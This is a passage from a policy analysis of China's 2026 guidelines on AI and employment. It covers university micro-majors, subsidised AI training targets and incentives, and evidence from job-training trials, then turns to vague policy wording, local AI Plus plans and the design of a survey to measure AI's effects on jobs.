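The better micro-majors involve companies from the start. At Xidian University in Xi'an, industry engineers belong to the teaching group for two micro-majors on HarmonyOS, a Chinese operating system, and revise the content with the teachers before each new course. *“微专业”上新 就业路更宽* (杨 and 耿, 2026) also reports that more than 80% of the 1,255 micro-majors in Shandong province have a company partner. At Yanshan University, company engineers teach more than half of the six courses in industrial control, using the same kinds of robots as factories.

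Companies take part because it helps them recruit. Liu Jun, a manager at a Wuhu company that helps teach new-media marketing, said the firm can watch students work over a long period and choose the best ones early, and that these recruits need less training. But many partnerships are shallower. Su Zhi, of Harbin Engineering University, told 新华每日电讯's *高校兴起“微专业” 如何微而有为* (2026) that universities still write most of the content and companies mainly help with the practical part. The same article lists vague aims, weak teaching and too little practice among the common faults.

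Universities report high placement rates. At Anhui Polytechnic University, 85% of the 40 students in the first two AI classes went on to related jobs. Shenzhen University says 93% of its micro-major graduates in the class of 2025 found work that matched the subject. In Guangxi, nearly 90% of more than 7,000 graduates who took micro-majors or vocational courses had a job or another recognised destination, such as further study.

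These rates do not show how much the courses helped. The 85% in Anhui is 34 people, and students who volunteer for extra weekend classes are probably more determined than most. 耳东 points out that the Guangxi graduates may also have gone to job fairs, done internships or had help from their university's careers office. He adds that employers seldom hire anyone for a micro-major certificate alone and find a finished project more convincing. He fears a race for certificates if universities mainly want enrolment figures and students mainly want another line on their CVs.

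Some provinces direct micro-majors at the students who need them most. Guangdong's education department targets degrees where fewer than half of the previous year's graduates had a job, further study or another destination arranged when they left. A micro-major for these students could have a poor placement rate and still do more good than one in Shenzhen with a rate of 93%. In May 2026, the education ministry announced a plan to track results and close weak micro-majors. If officials judge them by placement rates alone, the courses for students with the worst prospects could close first.

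### AI lessons for everybody

Task 8 also calls for AI teaching at every stage of education. Much of this comes from the "AI + education" action plan, which the education ministry and four other departments issued in April 2026. The plan aims for a complete system of AI education by 2030, covering every school level and the wider public, with AI training for all teachers. Beijing, Guangdong and Liaoning already require AI lessons in primary and secondary schools (Cang and Zhang, 2026, *High-tech skills to power real economy*), but ten-year-olds taking those lessons now will not look for work until the mid-2030s.

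People closer to working age can take free online courses. The national education platform has more than 1,000 on AI. In spring 2026 the ministry used the platform to offer graduating students a three-part programme, described in a notice from one participating college. Students took at least one course on the principles and ethics of AI, one combining AI with another subject, and one on using Chinese language models. Those who passed every part received an electronic certificate.

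In task 9 the General Office asks for more such courses. They are cheap and could reach millions of people, but a basic AI certificate helps an applicant stand out less as more applicants have one. General AI skills could still increase employment if they made workers productive enough for companies to expand, but they could also let companies do the same work with fewer people.

### How subsidised training works

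Task 9 builds on a national campaign called "Skills Light Up the Future" (技能照亮前程). The labour and finance ministries launched it in March 2025, and it runs until the end of 2027. 央视新闻 reported at the launch that, under the campaign's model, officials identify jobs that employers need to fill, trainers teach the skills, an approved body tests the trainees, and the employment service helps them find work.

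In July 2025 the State Council set a goal of providing subsidised training to more than 30 million people by the end of 2027 (Cheng, 2025, *New guideline aims to impart skills training to 30m people by 2027*). 环球网 reported the total for 2025. Subsidised courses had more than 8 million enrolments in the first three quarters of 2026 (邱, 2026, *前三季度 超800万人次接受补贴性培训*), and the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security aims for 50 million over the 15th Five-Year Plan period (袁, 2026, *开局起步“十五五”丨人社部：“十五五”时期力争开展补贴性职业技能培训5000万人次*).

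| Period | Subsidised training places |
|---|---|
| 2025, actual | More than 11 million |
| January–September 2026, actual | More than 8 million |
| 2026, target | More than 10 million |
| 2026–2030, target | 50 million |

The guidelines change what people study but do not come with an increase in the amount of training. The new target averages 10 million training places a year, slightly below what China achieved in 2025. These figures count places (人次) rather than people, so a person who takes two courses counts twice.

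In January 2026 the labour ministry announced five training programmes for the year, for AI skills, young people, migrant workers moving into care work, low-altitude flying and electric vehicles. By October the ministry described a broader scheme for everybody to learn AI, in an article that 扬子晚报 republished. The scheme includes general courses for all workers, digital engineering courses for people in specialised posts, and AI training for students.

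Jiangsu province had filled 258,000 AI training places by late November 2026, according to *今年江苏累计开展政府补贴性培训65万人次* (黄, 2026). The province provided 650,000 subsidised training places in total, so AI made up about 40% if that total includes all the AI courses.

Task 9 lists graduates and other young people, migrant workers and the unemployed as target groups for AI courses. Local lists can be longer. 宁夏回族自治区人力资源和社会保障厅's *关于做好2025年度政府补贴性职业技能培训工作的通知* (2025) includes people at risk of falling back into poverty, school leavers who are not continuing their studies, and company employees.

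Local governments organise much of the teaching as projects, in which they announce a course, choose a trainer and pay for a group of people to attend. In made-to-order courses, an employer first says what skills it needs. 央视网's *技能培训提升就业能力* (2026) reports that in Chongqing, for example, the labour bureau and a leading manufacturer of connected cars held the training on the production line. The General Office wants local governments to use public, company and specialist training bases for AI courses, and to add AI events to existing skills contests. Contests can help good candidates get noticed, but they suit people who already have the skill.

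The money comes from taxpayers and from unemployment insurance. Under Guizhou's rules, the province's employment subsidy fund is part of the ordinary government budget. Fujian's human resources department combines a similar fund with unemployment insurance and a special account for skills training.

In Fujian, a trainer submits a course plan to the local labour office, which checks it and supervises the teaching. To receive the subsidy, trainees must earn a state-recognised certificate, not just a certificate of completion. In some places, individuals can also claim subsidies for certificates. Wuxi's human resources bureau set rates in 2025 of 1,000 yuan for a beginner's certificate and 4,300 yuan for the highest level in its best-paid category. It pays 30% more for some advanced certificates in occupations with a shortage of workers. Shanghai has also raised its training subsidy for AI trainers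 by 30%.

The rules for claiming subsidies can exclude some of the people task 9 names. Shanghai's human resources bureau lets registered unemployed people claim its skills subsidy if they have a Shanghai household registration. Among people whose household registration is elsewhere, it lists only those working in Shanghai and students in their final year there. That list does not include a migrant worker from Anhui who has just lost a job in Shanghai.

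### What officials count

Officials set most training targets as numbers of training places or certificates. Fujian wants at least 80% of trainees in one of its programmes for graduating students to earn a certificate, and at least 35% to earn one at senior level. Nantong plans at least 20 teaching sites and 10,000 training places in the first year of its AI night schools.

Such targets are easy to meet without helping anybody find work. One Nantong session on AI in home textiles drew nearly 20,000 people online and in person, about twice the yearly target if every viewer counted as a trainee. Cang and Zhang spoke to two people who attended the night school. One learned to use AI to draft plans and advertising copy. The other, Wang Hao, runs a software company and came to sell a service rather than to learn how to use AI. Eight textile business owners got in touch after Wang presented a project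 there, and those contacts may lead to orders and eventually jobs.

Jiangsu's results show that 82% of people who took subsidised courses in Shuyang county were in work. If, for example, 78% of similar people who took no course also had jobs, training accounted for four percentage points. If many of the trainees already had jobs when they started, the comparison group should also include many people who had jobs then, and its employment rate might be even higher.

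Two of the province's success stories show different ways a course might help. Chen Zifan, a translation student in Nanjing, learned to produce content with AI and then joined a recruitment company, but Chen had a degree and might have found another office job without the training. Zhang, a woman in Yangzhou who had lived on odd jobs, took evening classes in nursing care. They led to a regular job at a nearby centre for the elderly, which raised her income by more than 3,000 yuan a month. China expects to need more workers in this field.

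### What trials of job training have found

The fairest way to measure what a course achieves is to offer places to applicants by lottery, then later compare the jobs and pay of those who were offered a place and those who were not.

*The Impact of Vocational Training for the Unemployed* (Hirshleifer, McKenzie and colleagues, 2016) evaluated Turkey's national vocational courses for the unemployed. The effect on employment was close to zero and not statistically significant, though applicants and programme officials had expected a much larger effect. Trainees got slightly better jobs in the first year, especially if a private company had run the course, but this advantage was gone after three years.

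Turkey's result was typical of developing countries. *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (McKenzie, 2017) reviewed trials in these countries and found an average gain in employment of 2.3 percentage points. If a government offers vocational training to 100 people, two or three get a job they would not otherwise have had.

A wider review, *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018), is more encouraging. It compared more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes, many of them in richer countries. Training raised employment by about two percentage points in the first year after a course, and by six to seven points later. The early effect is small partly because people look for work less while they are on a course.

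The delay is a bigger problem for AI training than for a trade like welding, which will not change much in the two years a qualification can take to benefit a worker. A course on a particular AI tool may be out of date before its benefits would normally appear.

Good evidence from China is scarcer. *Evaluating Job Training in Two Chinese Cities* (Bidani, Blunch and colleagues, 2009) studied workers who had lost their jobs in the reforms of state-owned companies, comparing those who retrained with similar workers who did not. Retraining helped workers find jobs in Wuhan but had little effect in Shenyang. The results differed even though both cities faced the same kind of crisis, so a good result in one Chinese city is weak evidence for the rest.

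*The Impact of Vocational Schooling on Human Capital Development in Developing Countries* (Loyalka and colleagues, 2016) used data on more than 10,000 high-school students in two Chinese provinces to compare those studying computing at vocational schools with similar students at academic ones. The vocational students ended up worse at mathematics and no better at computing, which suggests that years on a computing course may not improve students' computing skills. The study measured skills, not jobs, and vocational schools may have improved since.

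Sectoral training, which prepares people for particular jobs in one industry and works closely with its employers, has the best results. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed American trials and found that such training raised earnings by 12% to 34%. Several of the programmes taught IT skills, so their trials are the closest thing to a trial of AI courses. One of them, Year Up, gave young adults about six months of classes and then a six-month company internship.

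Staff on these programmes selected applicants who seemed able and motivated enough to finish, and supported them closely during and after the training. Both would be hard to reproduce for 10 million places a year. Shanghai's human resources bureau, for example, subsidises a 40-hour course for "AI ambassadors" that can be up to half online, which is very different from a year at Year Up. The American trainees also started work before language models existed, and some of the entry-level IT jobs they took are now among those most exposed to AI.

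Suppose 10 million unemployed people in China each took one course at 1,500 yuan, which is Wuxi's rate for an intermediate certificate in its top category. The total cost would be 15 billion yuan.

| Gain in employment | Extra people in work | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points | 230,000 | About 65,000 yuan |
| 6.5 points | 650,000 | About 23,000 yuan |

The true number is almost certainly lower, because many Chinese trainees already have jobs and can gain only better pay or security. Even so, the training could be worth the money at either figure if the jobs lasted.

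Some of those extra jobs would also be taken from other job seekers. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a French experiment with a scheme that helped educated young people find work. The share of job seekers who got help varied by area. After eight months, those who got help were more likely to have a stable job, but some of those jobs would otherwise have gone to people who got none. This happened most where jobs were scarce and job seekers competed mainly with other educated people. The French scheme gave advice rather than training, but a course can have the same effect when it makes one applicant more attractive to employers without creating a vacancy.

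With youth unemployment so high, many Chinese graduates are in a similar position to the French graduates. Training, like certificates, is more likely to raise total employment where employers have vacancies they cannot fill, as in elderly care. 耳东 makes a similar point about micro-majors, which can teach students a missing skill but cannot explain or fix a shortage of good jobs.

### Fraud and outdated courses

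Paying trainers for each trainee or certificate gives them a reason to invent trainees or pass people who have learned nothing. The British government closed its Individual Learning Accounts in England in November 2001, just over a year after their national launch, because dishonest trainers had claimed money for teaching that never took place. Almost any company could register as a trainer, and the government did little to check what it taught.

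Fujian requires trainees to pass a recognised test, which makes simple fraud harder. The labour ministry also plans an electronic training record for each person and a national map of training companies, which could help officials notice the same person attending two courses at once. None of these measures would identify training that takes place but has little value, such as the basic drills that kept data labellers in relocated communities from leaving between orders.

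Outdated courses waste money even without fraud. Fujian's current approved projects run until 31 December 2027, and AI tools will have changed several times by then. Trainers can update their materials, but the official test changes more slowly, and the subsidy depends on trainees passing it.

The main response to this problem is to design courses around employers' requests, since employers have little reason to request obsolete skills. In Changshu, trainees at a centre run with the electronics company Xiaomi can earn both a Xiaomi qualification and a state certificate for assembling smart devices. The centre then recommends them to Xiaomi's suppliers and partners. The state certificate is useful if the company stops hiring, because other employers can recognise it.

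Such courses are still rare. By the end of September 2026, local governments had set up 379 networks linking training, testing and employers, with 3,190 companies and 280,000 training places. That is no more than about 3.5% of the places China subsidised in the first nine months of the year. Technical schools aim to enrol 1.25 million students in 2026 and are also to open classes to order with leading companies, according to 钛媒体's *聚焦人工智能等领域，今年技工院校计划招生125万人* (2026). But a company that orders a class of new students has to predict what it will need when they finish.

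An employer may also use public money to train people it would have hired and trained anyway. Officials could reduce this by asking it to pay part of the cost or to hire a minimum number of people who have been out of work for some time.

Payment by results is another possible remedy. Fujian pays an extra 600 yuan for each person who finds work after a course of at least 20 hours. This is an improvement, but a certificate still brings in much more. Suppose 30 people take a course that carries a subsidy of 2,000 yuan per certificate. If 27 pass and ten find work, the certificates bring in 54,000 yuan and the jobs 6,000. Getting the last three trainees through the test would earn another 6,000 yuan, the same as finding jobs for ten more people.

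A bigger bonus would change that balance, but it would also give trainers a reason to pick applicants who were going to find work anyway and to put them into the first job available. The United States used targets for trainees' employment and earnings in its main job-training programme in the 1980s and 1990s. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) found that these short-term measures were poor predictors of trainees' long-run gains, and were sometimes negatively related to them. Paying only when someone is still employed after a year, and paying more for people who have been unemployed for longer, would reduce both problems.

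China could find out fairly cheaply which courses are worth paying for. When Chongqing University announced 42 micro-majors in June 2026, more students applied than it had places for. A medical AI micro-major at Sichuan University filled up as soon as it opened. If universities admitted qualified applicants to such courses by lottery, they could compare the jobs and pay of those who got in and those who didn't a year or two after graduation. Labour bureaus could do the same with popular night schools, using the social insurance records they already keep.

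## What the guidelines oblige anyone to do

The General Office tells officials to carry out the guidelines but does not require anyone to create a particular number of jobs. Most of the job-creation measures it words as instructions were already under way, and it only encourages many of the others. In the six weeks after publication, the main ministries promised further plans and continued older subsidies. Local governments' earlier AI plans suggest that cities will set targets for factories, datasets and companies, but not for jobs.

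### Instructions and encouragement

The strength of a Chinese policy measure depends a good deal on its verb. "Implement" (实施) usually goes with a named programme that somebody has to run. "Guide" (引导) and "support" (支持) require officials to do something but let them choose how much. "Encourage" (鼓励) leaves the decision to the company, college or local government concerned.

In 第一财经's text of tasks 1 to 5, 8 and 9, the General Office uses "encourage" seven times and "must" (要) once. The "must", in task 9, applies only to local governments that run project-based or made-to-order digital training, and requires them to keep that training close to the AI market's needs.

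The table sorts the main measures by whether they continue something, add something or only encourage it.

| Task | Existing programmes continued | New elements | Encouraged or guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Plus; job-retention loans | Loans explicitly open to AI firms | Core AI industry in the east; labelling and device-making inland |
| 2 | Start-up plan for small AI firms | Promise of equal access to data and algorithms | Simple digital products |
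| 3 | Two national investment funds; start-up services | A batch of open-source projects; four start-up models | None |
| 4 | New occupations and standards | None | Local professional titles and certification |
| 5 | AI upgrading of industry and farming | AI-driven services, with no named programme | Human-machine collaboration |
| 8 | AI lessons at every stage of education | None | Faster changes to degrees; more micro-majors |
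| 9 | "Skills Light Up the Future"; free online courses | A special AI training plan | Use of existing training bases; AI skills contests |

The new elements add less than they appear to. AI firms can get job-retention loans only "according to the rules" (按规定), so they have to meet the scheme's conditions like any other borrower. The promise about data and algorithms covers "lawful" use and creates no new legal right. The special training plan has its own title but no separate training places or money, and the labour ministry had already announced an AI training programme in January.

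The General Office's newest instruments are outside the job-creation tasks and are evidently meant more for watching for job losses. They include the unemployment buffer period in task 6, the employment risk reviews in task 7 and the special survey in task 17.

### Why the numbers are missing

The General Office does not explain why it set no job target, budget or deadline. One likely reason is that a single target would suit few places. Task 1 assigns different industries to the coast and the interior, and a labelling centre needs far more workers per yuan of revenue than a chip designer.

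Ministries and local governments hold most of the money in their own budgets. Shanghai, for example, turned a broad central aim into a funded course. To carry out AI Plus, the city's human resources bureau told its districts in 2026 to train "AI ambassadors". Districts can teach the course through targeted training, classes for company staff or projects of their own. The city's employment promotion centre updates the course standard and question bank, using money from existing projects.

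A national job target could also do harm. If a province had to report 50,000 new AI jobs, its easiest option would be to ask companies to give AI job titles to some of their existing programmers. Many companies may already be relabeling programming jobs this way in their advertisements.

The central government's numerical targets affect what local governments aim for. In its AI Plus plan of December 2025, the Chongqing government moved the State Council's 70% target for smart devices and AI agents forward from 2027 to 2026. It then set a target of more than 80% for 2027. The State Council gave no figure for jobs, and neither did Chongqing's plan.

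### Who has to act

The labour departments and the development and reform departments are to coordinate the work, but the General Office does not name a lead ministry for each task. Judging by the older programmes, the industry ministry would probably handle the start-up plan in task 2, the labour ministry occupations and training in tasks 4 and 9, and the education ministry most of task 8. Task 5 has no obvious lead ministry because it covers factories, farms and services.

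This could cause trouble because ministries of equal rank cannot give each other orders. To get the industry ministry to favour start-ups that hire more people, the labour ministry would have to persuade it or take the matter to the State Council.

Chongqing's AI Plus plan assigns responsibility more clearly. The executive vice-mayor, who outranks the heads of the city's bureaus, convenes the coordinating body, and the development and reform commission hosts its office. The plan names the bodies responsible for each item. For the item on jobs, these are the human resources bureau and the economy and information commission.

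The central government has a similar arrangement for its five-year employment plan. According to 果, the labour ministry is implementing a document that divides the plan's main tasks among departments, and it wants provinces to issue their own employment plans quickly. Those provincial plans would be well suited to including local versions of the October guidelines.

### The first six weeks

In an account of its work published around the start of November, the labour ministry promises to implement the guidelines "fully" (全面落实). The specific employment payments it lists already existed: the insurance refund for firms that keep staff, the hiring subsidy and a subsidy for workers who improve their skills.

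The ministry's most relevant new work is on services. At the October press conference, Li Zhong said the ministry and other departments would draw up a document on using the growth of services to increase employment. In November the ministry listed a campaign on the same subject among its next steps. Such a document could give task 5 the programme it lacks, but Li described services as the main channel for employment in general and did not link the document to AI.

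The National Development and Reform Commission, the other coordinator, held a press conference on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its innovation and high-technology department, promised to monitor job displacement more closely and adapt social security to changing forms of work, 第一财经 reported. Wang also wants the national classification of occupations to include "model trainers" and data labellers. It already lists AI trainers, a category that covers labellers, so this will change little unless the commission means separate entries.

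Wang's plans for AI Plus may matter more for jobs. The commission will first look for uses of AI in mining, work at heights, disaster relief and other dangerous, dirty or tiring work, which fits task 6. It will also write more detailed plans for key industries and a guide that classifies uses of AI. Wang did not say that the guide would classify uses by their likely effect on employment, but if it did so even partly, officials could use it for the risk reviews in task 7.

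On 11 September, six weeks before the guidelines came out, the industry ministry published a plan for AI and software. 第一财经 summarised its purpose as the "employment-friendly" development of the software industry, with software agents and intelligent services meant to create more room for jobs. The guidelines also use the term "employment-friendly", but it is hard to apply to software, because programming is among the work most exposed to language models, and a company that sells agents may reduce its customers' need for programmers.

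On 21 November, a national pilot base for AI in human resources services opened in Chongqing. These bases are part of task 11, on smarter employment services. Xinhua reported that the plans include one industry model and 27 high-quality datasets, five of which the base has built. It has also made four AI agents for work such as attracting skilled people and checking job advertisements. Better matching could fill some vacancies faster. But the opening is weak evidence that the guidelines changed anything, because the base has so far produced datasets and software, and Chongqing had been planning it since at least December 2025.

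It is too early to draw conclusions from missing plans, because such documents normally take months, as they did after AI Plus. The industry ministry MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), written with seven other bodies, dates from 25 December 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) followed in April. 包头市人民政府's *包头市“人工智能+”行动实施方案（2026—2028年）* (2026), the plan of the city of Baotou in Inner Mongolia, cites both the State Council's opinion and a regional plan, so the policy had already passed through two higher levels of government.

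| Plan | Date | Time after the release of AI Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Hunan province | October 2025 | 1 to 2 months |
| Chongqing | 13 December 2025 | 3½ months |
| "AI + manufacturing" | 25 December 2025 | 4 months |
| "AI + education" | 2 April 2026 | 7 months |
| Baotou | 22 May 2026 | 9 months |

At the same pace, a quick province would respond to the guidelines by late December 2026, a ministry between February and May 2027, and a city like Baotou in July 2027.

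### What Hunan and Chongqing did with AI Plus

Hunan's plan of October 2025 called for employment risk assessments of AI applications and for innovation resources to go towards job creation, with the aim of "reducing the impact on employment". The State Council had asked for both measures two months earlier in much the same words, although Geopolitechs presents Hunan as going further than other provinces. Repeating the measures in a provincial document makes them a duty for Hunan's own officials, but the plan does not explain how to assess a project.

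Chongqing's AI Plus plan is more detailed. It calls on officials to find new jobs in data engineering and intelligent services, monitor staffing at important companies and train registered unemployed people for AI occupations. It also calls for companies to develop products for flexible staffing and for "super individuals" (超级个体), people who do the work of a team with AI. The city published an abridged version, so the full plan may contain more.

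The Chongqing government's five-year AI plan, published in July 2026, repeats the aim of finding jobs in data engineering and intelligent services and adds loans, subsidies and workspace. The city will also build a platform to predict unemployment risks, so that officials can intervene before people lose their jobs. These measures are more practical than Hunan's two phrases, but the plan does not give the size of the subsidies or the number of people they should help.

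Most of the numbers in the plan concern technology. Only two of its main indicators are binding, and both concern content. Illegal information may make up at most 5% of training data, and at least 90% of what models generate must pass inspection. Besides its AI-run factories, the city wants 30 AI hospitals and 15 AI homes for the elderly.

Some of Chongqing's other aims could reduce employment. The plan promotes unstaffed shops and explores the use of driverless street sweepers. The bureau that deploys the sweepers will have a figure to report, but the cleaners they replace may not be counted in any indicator. The city could correct this at the plan's mid-term review by deciding to count jobs as well. Officials have also promised a "mechanism" for responding to AI's effects on employment.

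### Room to experiment, or room to avoid the question

The kinder reading of the vague wording is that nobody yet knows which measures work, so provinces should try different ones. Sebastian Heilmann's *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008) describes how local governments in China often tried out reforms with the centre's approval, and the centre then spread the successful ones. The labour ministry plans something similar. Li Zhong said in October that it would create demonstration areas and workplaces for high-quality employment. According to 张, he called them "show flats" (样板间) for other places to copy.

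Policy trials can mislead, however. Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied China's trials since 1980 in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021) and found that more than 80% favoured economically stronger places. Ambitious local officials also put in extra resources to make the trials succeed, which other places could not match when the policy became national. A training scheme that works among the AI companies of Shanghai's Xuhui district could therefore fail in a county that has none.

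On a less charitable reading, officials will report whatever is easy to count. Kevin O'Brien and Li Lianjiang found a similar pattern in *Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China* (1999). Rural officials enforced birth quotas and collected taxes, which their superiors could measure, and often neglected other policies that villagers liked better. Officials carrying out the job-creation tasks already have training places, certificates, start-up communities and loan balances to report, all of which can rise while employment falls.

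So far the second reading fits the evidence better. Chongqing is a capable city with a detailed plan, but it counted AI-run factories and not the people working in them. This is not necessarily evasion, because a city can decide how many factories to equip but has little control over whether their customers buy more. Few officials volunteer for a target they might miss through no fault of their own.

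Policymakers also learn very little from experiments unless every province measures the same thing. The General Office could have let provinces choose their methods but required each to report employment and pay at supported firms and similar unsupported ones. It asks provinces only to refer "major matters" to the centre.

### What the task 17 survey would have to show

Task 17 offers the best chance of filling this gap. The General Office wants a special survey that continuously tracks how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how skill needs change. It also wants research centres on AI and employment, built on the existing resources of universities and institutes, and more research on income distribution through the National Social Science Fund. It does not say who will run the survey or require anyone to publish the results.

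The authorities intend to use industrial electricity consumption, social insurance records and mobile payments for the monitoring system in the June employment plan, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. These data arrive quickly and cover many people. If a factory's electricity use rises while its number of insured workers falls, it may have automated. But the same pattern would appear if it had moved staff to an agency, and the authorities would need a survey to find out whether AI was involved.

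To allow a judgement on the job-creation tasks, the organisers would have to publish at least the following:

| Subject | What to publish | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Share of workplaces using AI and what for, under one fixed definition | Treating a mention of AI as use |
| Jobs created | New posts, with renamed posts listed separately | Counting relabelled programmers |
| Jobs replaced | Dismissals and unfilled vacancies, including at firms without AI | Missing losses at competitors |
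| Skills | Qualifications of the people firms actually hired | Relying on wish lists in advertisements |
| Workers | Jobs, pay and hours of the same people a year later | Treating a move to delivery work as no loss |
| Support | Which loans, subsidies or courses each firm and worker received | Crediting policy with jobs that would have existed anyway |

The survey would also have to be large. If AI displaced 0.2% of China's 475 million urban workers in a year, or about 950,000 people, a simple random sample of 10,000 workers would include about 20 of them. The national estimate would then have a margin of error of roughly 420,000 either way. With 100,000 workers, the margin would shrink to about 130,000. Real surveys usually interview people in clusters, such as whole neighbourhoods, which widens the margin.

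Even a survey of 100,000 people would give little local detail. Gong Piming, who in 2025 described China's systems for monitoring AI's effects on jobs as weak, wants indicators by region, industry and occupation. If the sample were spread evenly over 31 provinces, it would include about 3,200 workers in each, of whom six or seven would have lost work to AI, too few to break down by occupation. The organisers could address this by interviewing more people in the most exposed occupations, or by linking the survey to the government's social insurance records.

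The research centres could help if they had the anonymous individual answers as well as the published averages. They could then check, for example, whether firms with job-retention loans kept more staff than similar firms without them. Task 16 calls for more data-sharing, but only between government departments.

The first round of the survey would be the baseline for every later comparison, so its timing matters. The industry ministry's start-up plan and the current training campaign have already begun. If the first interviews took place in 2028, both would be over or nearly over before anyone had recorded what employment looked like without them.
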